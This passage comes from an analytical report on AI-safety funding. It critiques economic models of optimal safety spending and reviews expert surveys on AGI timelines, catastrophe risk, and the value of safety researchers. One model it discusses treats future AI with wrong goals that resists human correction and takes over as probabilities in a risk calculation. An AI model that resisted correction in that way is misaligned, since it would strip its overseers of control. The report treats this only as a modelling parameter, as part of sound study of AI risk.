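| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
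| T = 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| T = 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| A future population the size of today's also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Halving the risk and halving the value of life give the same 8.3 percent because δ₀, φ and the value of life affect the optimum only through their product. Optimal spending is the same for a 10 percent risk of which money can remove a twentieth as for a 1 percent risk of which it can remove half. Better estimates of the overall risk therefore can't determine how much to spend without an estimate of φ.

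The effect of ξ is less regular, because spending falls if ξ is much lower or much higher than 0.5. If safety work is nearly useless, it isn't worth buying, and if it is very effective, a small amount is enough. Solving the equation for other values shows that the best spending peaks at 15.9 percent, when ξ is about 0.47. The midpoint of the range therefore gives almost the highest spending that any value of ξ could.

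Spending falls all the way to zero if even the first dollar costs more than it brings. In the approximate version this happens when

ξ · T · WTP < 1

At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Dividing either φ or ξ by five lowers it to 0.6, and setting δ₀ to 0.1 percent lowers it to 0.3. With the exact equation and the other inputs at baseline, optimal spending is zero if φ is below about 0.12, ξ is below about 0.15, or δ₀ is below about 0.24 percent. These values are all within the stated ranges, and a third of his random draws of the inputs gave zero spending.

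### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP fails a simple cost-benefit check. Over ten years it adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life, so a society would be better off spending nothing.

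The cause appears to be mismatched units. The value of remaining life is 180 *years* of consumption, but the society divides ten years of income between safety and consumption. The calculation treats both as if they were in the same unit, so it counts one year of sacrifice when the society makes ten. The condition for zero spending has the same problem. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the avoidable risk. Removing all of that risk is worth 60 percent of a year's GDP, so the benefit is about 30 percent of the cost. Multiplying by T raises this ratio from 0.3 to 3.

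He handles this correctly in his introduction. He takes a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk, spreads it over 10 to 20 years, and gets 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

Because only the product of the inputs matters, charging for all ten years has the same effect as dividing δ₀ by ten. The best spending is then zero at a risk of 1 percent, 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent, and the earlier 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. The surveys he cites have medians of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so someone who accepts those medians and 0.5 for both φ and ξ should still spend a large share of GDP, according to the model. But the paper's claim that large spending is justified even at a cautious 1 percent doesn't hold, at least with these values of φ and ξ.

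### How cheap safety is allowed to be

Stopping the range of ξ at 0.99 seems to leave out almost nothing. The table below makes this easier to judge by translating ξ into the cost of halving the avoidable risk. It uses a US GDP of about $29 trillion and keeps the other inputs at the baseline. The first three figures in the fourth column are from Jones, and the rest come from solving his equation.

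| ξ | Cost of halving the avoidable risk | In dollars | Best yearly spending, original equation | Best yearly spending, charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1 years' GDP | $90 trillion | 7.2% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 year's GDP | $29 trillion | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 43% of a year's GDP | $12 trillion | 12.5% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 15% of a year's GDP | $4.4 trillion | 7% | 2% |
| Almost exactly 1 | 1% of a year's GDP | $290 billion | 0.9% | 0.5% |
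| Almost exactly 1 | 0.1% of a year's GDP | $29 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The range therefore rules out halving the avoidable risk for less than about $4 trillion. Many people who fund AI safety must believe that a smaller sum would be enough. At ξ = 0.5, the roughly $1.85 billion that Manifund expects funders to give in 2026 would remove about 1/23,000 of the avoidable risk. In Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model, by contrast, raising the starting money from $2 billion to $4 billion adds about ten percentage points to the discounted chance of success. The two models' figures for what $2 billion buys, neither of which is based on data, differ more than a thousandfold, before allowing for the years in which the money grows in the 2022 model.

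If safety is as cheap as in the last row, the best level of spending is about 0.1% of GDP, or roughly $25 billion to $35 billion a year. That is still more than ten times expected giving in 2026, so the case that philanthropists alone spend too little is stronger than the case for spending several percent of GDP.

### Willingness to pay without effectiveness

A modeller can avoid guessing φ and ξ by leaving effectiveness out. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner do this by putting a price on removing the risk completely, regardless of how far spending could reduce it. As inputs, they use public guesses of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The guesses range from about 0 percent, given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to nearly 100 percent.

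Their model splits that total into the chances that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that it resists correction if they go wrong later. Nobody had asked the experts for these four numbers, so Growiec and Prettner made up values that roughly reproduce each expert's total. They warn readers not to attribute these values to the experts. Very different values can give nearly the same total. Setting all four to 0.5 gives 19 percent, while setting arrival to 1 and the others to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, in that order, gives 20 percent.

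How they split the risk affects their conclusion. They report that a society would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year even on LeCun's low estimate, which they represent with a 1 percent chance of wrong goals and a 1 percent chance of incorrigibility. The total risk they match to his view is 0.01 percent, because they also assume a 0.5 percent chance of a takeover. But the payment calculation starts from a takeover that has already happened, so the society is paying to remove a risk of about 2 percent, two hundred times that total.

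Risk aversion has an even larger effect, and it is a preference that no survey of AI experts would supply. With a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent economic growth after a takeover, raising the risk-aversion coefficient from 1 to 1.5 lowers the extinction risk the modeled society will tolerate from 45 percent to 0.28 percent.

### A scenario as a source of inputs

Gan asks the narrower question of whether the computing power ("compute") an AI company needs for more safety research should come from serving customers or from research that makes its models more capable. A regulator in the model splits compute among these three uses to minimize the chance of catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may reduce services to customers only by a set amount and may delay each advance by no more than a year.

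The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. For the risks of that period, he relied on a worked example that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 with its proposals for slowing AI development. The table sorts his main inputs by source.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Borrowed from the worked example |
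| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Borrowed; he also tries 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a safety-case regime | 40% | Borrowed; treating the regime as a 12-month pause is his own assumption |
| Longest delay allowed | 12 months | Borrowed, from a judgment that a rival needs about a year to catch up |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed; Anthropic's accounts show its compute spending growing this fast from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
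| Shares of compute for capability, safety and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed; Anthropic's accounts put paying customers at no more than 27 to 38% of compute spending |
| Research speed and quality of service at the end | 10 times the start | Assumed |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Assumed |
| Returns exponent for the other half | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Services that customers may lose | 11.5% of those in the takeoff period | A policy setting that he chose |

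Borrowing inputs from one scenario has an advantage over assembling separate ranges, because the same people considered the length of the takeoff and its danger together. The drawback is that the model also inherits their mistakes. For compute growth and the compute shares, readers can use the company accounts to check an assumption against what actually happened. The assumed customer share of 45 percent is well above any share consistent with those accounts.

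### From a judgment about risk to the productivity of research

The model also needs a rate at which safety research makes later AI less dangerous. No one has measured it, so Gan worked backwards from two borrowed judgments: a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a 40 percent chance under a safety-case regime, in which a company must make a reasoned case that its next step is safe before taking it.

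He first converts each probability P into a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − P), which is easier to scale up and down. The 75 percent becomes 1.39 and the 40 percent becomes 0.51. Then he treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues with its usual 5 percent of compute. Each month of that research adds an amount σ to the stock of safety knowledge, and t months of it multiply all later hazard by e^(−σt). For the pause to have the effect that the forecasters described, σ must satisfy

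(h/σ)(1 − e^(−12σ)) + 1.39 · e^(−12σ) = 0.51

The first term is the small hazard during the pause, with h about 0.2 percent a month. The second is the original hazard, reduced by an extra year of safety knowledge. Solving for σ gives 0.086, which means that every eight months of ordinary safety research halves the remaining danger.

That is a very productive research field, and the result depends on treating the safety-case regime as a pause. Such a regime could also lower risk by keeping dangerous models out of use, or by making companies look harder for problems. Crediting the whole improvement to an extra year of research therefore probably overstates what research does. Gan acknowledges that treating the regime as a pause is a modelling choice and that it makes safety research productive.

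Even without that problem, the fitted number depends on the judgment. If the pause lowered the chance of catastrophe to 30 percent, danger would halve every six months. If it lowered the chance only to 50 percent, danger would halve every twelve months. The best plan he found that takes compute only from customers leaves a 43 percent chance of catastrophe in the first case and 58 percent in the second, compared with 51 percent at baseline. If he instead starts from a 25 percent chance at full speed, that plan leaves 14 percent. These risk levels come largely from the borrowed judgments.

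### Who gives up the compute

The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research depends much less on the borrowed risk figures. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when the company no longer needs that research and can give its compute to customers. But the delay also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models exist.

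If customers can use all of the freed compute, finishing late deprives them of a lot of service. In that case, Gan finds that taking compute from customers removes 0.084 units of hazard per unit of lost service, while taking it from research removes 0.062. If customers can use none of the freed compute, the figure for research rises to 0.111, and research becomes the better source. The two sources are equal when customers get 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. Customers had 45 percent before, and they can have at most 95 percent afterwards, because safety research keeps 5 percent.

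Changing the full-speed risk from 75 percent to anything between 5 and 90 percent does not move this break-even point, because the hazard reductions from both sources change in the same proportion. Readers who think the AI Futures Project is far too pessimistic can therefore still use this part of the result. Safety productivity would have to be less than about a seventh of the fitted value for customers to be the cheaper source even when they can't use the freed compute.

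The assumed 50 percent for capability research matters more. One percentage point is a smaller fraction of a large research budget than of a small one, so taking it away causes less delay. Giving up a point delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months when capability research has half of the compute and by 0.09 months when it has 65 percent. This small difference raises the break-even customer share from 63.5 percent to 97.4 percent, which is more than customers could ever have. Once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, it is the cheaper source no matter how much freed compute customers can use.

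Company data exist for this input. Anthropic's registration statement, filed in October 2026 before its stock market listing, implies that at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. Under the assumed shares, and if customers can use freed compute, extra safety research should come at customers' expense. Using the 2026 figure instead, with every judgment about catastrophe unchanged, Gan concludes that the company should slow its capability research.

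The reversal is uncertain, because the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety research as well as capability research. Anthropic estimated from one week of 2026 that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute. At that rate, if paying customers took 27 percent of the total, free users and internal use would need to take only about 5 percent to bring capability research below 64 percent. The figures also measure dollars rather than chips, and they moved by 11 points within a year, while the model holds the shares fixed. The estimates he cites for OpenAI fall on both sides of 64 percent, with research and development taking about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

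Evidence on another input also favours taking compute from research. The baseline values services by the square root of their quantity, a convenient assumption about how quickly the value of extra service declines. Studies of demand for language models find that a 1 percent price cut raises use by just over 1 percent in the short run. If prices reflect what the last unit is worth to customers, the value of extra service falls much faster than the square root implies, and taking compute from customers who already have little of it loses a great deal of value. Customers may respond more strongly over longer periods, which would weaken this evidence.

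Other inputs that could reverse the answer have no such data. If nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half, extra safety compute adds little, and slowing capability research is always the better way to supply it. If the returns exponent is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the break-even customer share is 95 percent, the most that customers can have, so the two sources are equally good even when customers can use everything. Cook's interval for his returns exponent ran from 0.1 to 0.6, though his exponent applies to dollars and to all research rather than half of it.

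## Timelines and risk from surveys and forecasting panels

Jones set his baseline risk well below the surveys he cited, and Gan relied on a single group of forecasters. A modeller could instead draw on surveys and forecasting panels, which have collected thousands of opinions on two of the missing inputs, the arrival date of AGI and the probability of catastrophe. Median arrival dates range from 2032 to 2098, depending on who answers and how the question describes AGI.

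### The surveys and their milestones

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, the project wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The remaining respondents' combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance that "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will arrive by 2042.

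The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert sees an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert puts the chance that it happens by 2039 at 25 percent, by 2050 at 50 percent and by 2065 at 75 percent.

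A forecast of what panelists will agree on is easy to misread. An earlier question asked what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. A panelist who expects a quarter of her colleagues to choose "rapid" is not giving rapid progress a 25 percent chance. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after a critic pointed out the error. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) also objects that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI by 2030. The 2026 question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that panelists will agree, which could happen some time after the system itself arrives.

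Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and revise them. In late July 2026, the median forecast of its roughly 1,900 forecasters for the first general AI system was October 2032. To count, a system must pass a long conversation test, exams in many subjects and a programming test, and assemble a model car from instructions. The median for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", was August 2028.

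The safety leaders' figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and on reducing other threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045.

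| Respondents | When they answered | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers, same survey | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Panel of AI experts | April–May 2026 | The panel agrees that AI outperforms professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
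| Superforecasters on that panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | One system passes four kinds of test | 2032 |
| AI-safety leaders | February 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |

The difficulty of the milestones doesn't explain the order of these dates. The researchers' date for AI doing every task, including physical work, is eight years earlier than the panel's date for AI outperforming professionals at desk work, even though doing every task looks harder.

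Under looser definitions, AGI may already have arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 percent said that AGI already exists, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. A funding model whose deadline is AGI can't use an arrival date in the past, so a modeller has to choose a milestone that marks the end of useful preparation. None of these surveys included a direct question about such a milestone.

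### One event, two descriptions

The 2042 date for *tasks* and the 2098 date for *occupations* both come from the 2024 survey. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 56 years later. In the 2023 survey, covered in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

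A second framing effect is about what the question leaves blank. Half of the respondents receive a probability and fill in the number of years, and the other half receive a number of years and fill in the probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023. The medians are:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
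|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task, the median answer was 20 years. When they were instead given a number of years and asked for the chance, the median was only 30 percent at 20 years and did not reach 50 percent until 40 years. This change in wording alone doubles the time to even odds. Asking about occupations rather than tasks has a larger effect.

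Smaller differences between the questions may also contribute to the gap. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about all occupations follows a series on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which could remind people of work that is hard to automate. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Its *FAQ* explains that the project kept all the framings in later rounds because earlier rounds showed that answers depend on the framing.

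Adamczewski gives the two milestones equal weight because no one knows which wording brings out people's considered views. His combined curve reaches 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103. He also checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for at least one milestone, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. A modeller who takes "the survey median" from other papers will therefore probably find only the earlier date.

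### Safety leaders and AI researchers

The safety leaders' median is nine years earlier than the AI researchers' 2042. The leaders answered 14 months later, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers' median had moved five years earlier in the 14 months before their survey. At that rate, it would have reached about 2037 by the time the leaders answered, leaving a gap of four years. The leaders' milestone is also easier to reach, since it can be met while machines still can't do nearly 10 percent of jobs.

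Selection probably affects the results too. People who think AGI is a century away have little reason to build a career around its dangers, so few of them become safety leaders. One critic said the summit's organisers chose guests partly for their agreement with a particular circle, and sent them influential memos before polling them. An organiser accepted that the guests were not a cross-section of opinion, but replied that many had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the wider community as "a small world". If its members have persuaded one another, the 59 answers provide less evidence than 59 independent judgments would. Many safety funders belong to the same community, so the survey partly reflects what they already believe.

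The surveys of researchers have selection problems of their own. A reader's comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) points out that only 15 percent replied and that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. The response rate fell to about 10 percent in the next round. Most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, but those who replied may still have differed in opinion from those who didn't. The survey also probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, because these companies publish less than they used to at the conferences it draws on.

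A large sample of AI researchers is better evidence of what the field thinks, while safety leaders have spent more time thinking about AI timelines and risk. Neither advantage shows which group predicts better, and neither group has a track record of predicting when anything comparable to AGI would arrive.

### The risk of catastrophe

In the newest AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The safety leaders estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent.

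Within each group the range is so wide that the median represents few people. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of the researchers' answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. In Jones's model, when the cost of all ten years of spending is counted, moving from the lower quartile to the median raises optimal spending from nothing to 15.8 percent of GDP a year. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, the middle 90 percent of nonzero answers about extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 percent.

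The definition of catastrophe matters as much as the definition of AGI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the survey's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A severe financial crash could exceed the second figure without threatening humanity's survival, so putting one of these probabilities into an extinction model would be a mistake.

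Jones's δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, but a survey respondent predicting the future normally allows for the safety work and regulation she expects. Even a precise answer would therefore not quite match δ₀. If she gives a 10 percent risk and thinks those efforts will halve it, her δ₀ is 20 percent. The surveys do not separate the risk without such efforts from the risk with them. They also do not supply Cook and Corlouer's starting chance of success, because that excludes cases in which effort makes no difference.

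### From three points to a curve

A timing model requires a probability for every year, but forecasters usually give only two or three points on the curve, so someone has to fill in the rest.

In October 2022, the month in which Cook and Corlouer published their model, the Metaculus forecast gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2072. A common choice for waiting times is the log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The probability that AGI arrives within t years of 2022 is then

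P(t) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of the median wait, and σ sets the spread. Two constants can match only two points exactly. To match the dates for 25 and 50 percent, which are 8 and 18 years away, one sets μ = ln 18 and σ = ln(18/8) / 0.674, or 1.20. The year 2027 is five years away, and (ln 5 − ln 18) / 1.20 is −1.07, which corresponds to a probability of 14 percent. The other two pairs of points give different curves. (The figures in this table come from the formula, not from Metaculus.)

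| Points that the curve matches | σ | Chance of AGI by 2027 | What the curve gives at the third point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 and 2040 | 1.20 | 14% | 80% by 2072, instead of 75% |
| 2030 and 2072 | 1.36 | 15% | 47% by 2040, instead of 50% |
| 2040 and 2072 | 1.51 | 20% | 30% by 2030, instead of 25% |

The chance of AGI within five years therefore depends on a judgment about the 2070s. In a log-normal curve, one constant, σ, sets the width on both sides of the median. The forecasters' long tail of late dates requires a large σ, which also moves probability into the next few years, although nobody said that early arrival was more likely. The result also depends on the family of curves. The Weibull, another common two-constant curve, gives 16, 17 and 25 percent for the same three pairs.

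Adamczewski found the same problem in the AI Impacts data. Earlier analyses had fitted a gamma curve, which also has two constants, to the three points that each researcher gave. For one researcher who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable. A modeller who uses a single forecast, such as the one from Metaculus, has no other fits to average out a bad one.

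How one combines respondents' answers matters more. The usual method averages everyone's probabilities for a given year. Adamczewski took the median instead, with very little confidence that this was an improvement. In 2023, the median answer for the automation of all occupations within ten years was 0 percent, and the mean was 6 percent. A funder who thinks any of the respondents might be right should use the mean, because the median discards the views of the minority who expect early AGI, and those views would most affect spending now.

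Averaging also preserves disagreement, which is a large part of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation across their questions came from differences between experts and about half from the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. If that split also holds for AGI dates, the standard deviation of the combined curve is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. The spread of the safety leaders' medians, by contrast, leaves out each leader's own uncertainty. Half of their medians fall within five years of one another, but one person's distribution can be far wider. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, gave a 10 percent chance of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2195.

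The Forecasting Research Institute's figures assume that the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. Multiplying them by the 80 percent chance of that gives a probability of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This adjustment scales every spending schedule's score equally, so it affects how much to spend but not when.

The choice of forecasting group changes the early part of the curve far more than the choice of points to fit. A log-normal curve starting in 2026 and fitted to the panel experts' conditional dates gives AGI a 0.6 to 2.4 percent chance of arriving by 2030, depending on the pair of points. The safety leaders who answered an optional question about when the chance of AGI would reach 25 percent gave a median date of 2030. Two funders who each relied on a different credible survey could therefore differ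 more than tenfold on the probability that their grants must take effect within four years.

Forecasters can also predict the inputs to a timeline model instead of the date itself. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with the inputs to a model by Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends. Epoch's default inputs give a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70 percent chance by 2050. Those inputs extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff. Researchers can check forecasts of inputs such as spending on computing power within a few years, but the resulting timeline still depends on the model that connects the inputs to AGI.

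### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best test so far comes from the 2022 tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Hadshar, writing with the institute, says they spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The institute, which ran the tournament, later compared their short-run forecasts with events. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent.

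One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But more recent forecasts have also underestimated the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May METR, the nonprofit that runs the measurement, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. About five-sixths of the progress that the experts expected over eight months had occurred within 18 days. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from an earlier wave of the institute's survey, concluded from benchmark results that the median expert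 was substantially underestimating progress.

These misses are a reason to give early dates more weight than the panel medians do, but they don't show how much more. Several benchmarks can rise quickly for the same reason, so the errors are not independent. Forecasters also have to judge how much a benchmark result matters outside the test. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel experts' forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 points, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8. The experts may have been slow to learn from their mistakes, or they may have had good reason to think that benchmark results are weak evidence about the wider economy.

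In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risk of catastrophe. A modeller therefore can't choose a value for δ₀ by copying the most accurate forecasters. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may be of little use for predicting an event with no precedents, and the tournament has no resolved questions on extinction that could test this.

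### How the medians have moved

AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical from round to round, which makes changes over time easier to interpret. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first round, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers the second.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
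| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait shortened by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, compared with the eight years it would have shortened by if opinions about the date had stayed the same. The date for all occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2098 two years later.

Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. If they expect next year's forecast to be earlier, they should make their current forecast earlier. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers have been slow to update, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and surprised nearly everyone. Expert dates also have not always moved earlier. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom,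 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for human-level AI was between 2040 and 2050, about where the researchers' median is again now. However, that survey used a different group of experts and a less demanding milestone.

The Metaculus median moved from 2040 to 2032 in less than four years. The passage of time alone should have made it later, because each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates. On the three log-normal curves fitted earlier, four years without AGI would move the 2022 median to between 2043 and 2046. The forecasters must therefore have seen evidence strong enough to offset this delay and also bring the median forward by eight years.

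The safety leaders' February median may also be out of date. On 5 November 2026, METR released a report estimating that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones reports that Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027, and that others in the community have become much more alarmed about the next few years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outside forecasters can't judge how far to move their dates.

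## Returns judged by grantmakers and safety researchers

Forecasting panels estimate AI arrival dates and probabilities of disaster, but not what a dollar of safety spending achieves. Grantmakers form a view on this whenever they choose between proposals, and safety researchers see which projects succeed. A few people have tried to turn that experience into numbers.

### What a researcher is worth

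*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports answers from a blogger's readers who had experience in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The blogger particularly wanted replies from people who had made grants. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses and dropped the rest, mostly because the respondent had failed a comprehension question. Respondents valued everything as a multiple of one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. The blogger chose this unit over dollars because a dollar means different things to people who manage very different sums.

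One item was $1 million given to a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer valued a researcher at $125,000, so the $1 million was worth eight researchers. Some other medians in the table are reconstructed from ratios that readers quoted in the comments.

| Item | Worth in researchers | At $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| US AI policy improves by 5 percentage points | 65 | $8.1 million |
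| One big company's safety policies improve by 5 points | 20 | $2.5 million |
| One extraordinary policy specialist | 15 | $1.9 million |
| One technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| One AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| One typical policy researcher | 0.7 | $87,500 |

The first row drew the most objections. One commenter found it wildly implausible that so large an improvement was worth only $8.1 million, because the US government has a $6 trillion budget and can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seem fairly influential, so $8 million might buy the improvement.

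Part of this disagreement is about wording. The blogger defined the improvement as moving the centre of the range of possible policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile, as ranked by the respondent. Someone who thinks the policies near the middle of that range are about equally useless will give the move a low value, even if she thinks government matters enormously. The descriptions of people were also loose. One commenter thought researchers who fit the description of an exceptional researcher could differ more than ten-thousandfold in impact.

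Separating policy people from technical people, or giving more weight to experienced respondents, hardly changed the medians. A commenter who analysed the raw answers found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too. The respondents therefore seem to have had coherent opinions, which is reassuring about the questions but is little evidence that the values are right. The blogger warned that the $125,000 figure came from a wide range of estimates and recommended the results only as a very rough starting point.

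The unit also makes it hard to tell what more money would buy. The blogger specified a researcher "at the center, not the margin", meaning a typical graduate rather than the additional one that a larger budget would pay for. According to one commenter, adding a place at MATS cost only a fourth or a fifth of $100,000, the blogger's rounded value for a researcher. If the additional graduate were as good as the typical one, a dollar given to MATS would do four or five times as much as a dollar given to a grantmaker. Another commenter objected that the additional graduate is worse than the median one, and that other people have already paid for much of her preparation. The first, who wrote as a member of the MATS team, doubted that she would be even 20 percent worse, because mentors choose by their own criteria and an extra place often brings in a mentor whom the programme couldn't otherwise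 support. Neither cited data on what the additional graduates went on to do.

### Comparing grants in pairs

People may find it easier to compare two projects than to estimate the value of one. Sempere (2022) tested this on safety grants in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, after his earlier experiment with research documents.

In the earlier experiment, six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a wiki stub to a well-known book. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The six mostly agreed on the ranking but not on how much more valuable one document was than another. One participant judged his top document to be worth about 100,000 times his bottom one, while for another the ratio was about four trillion.

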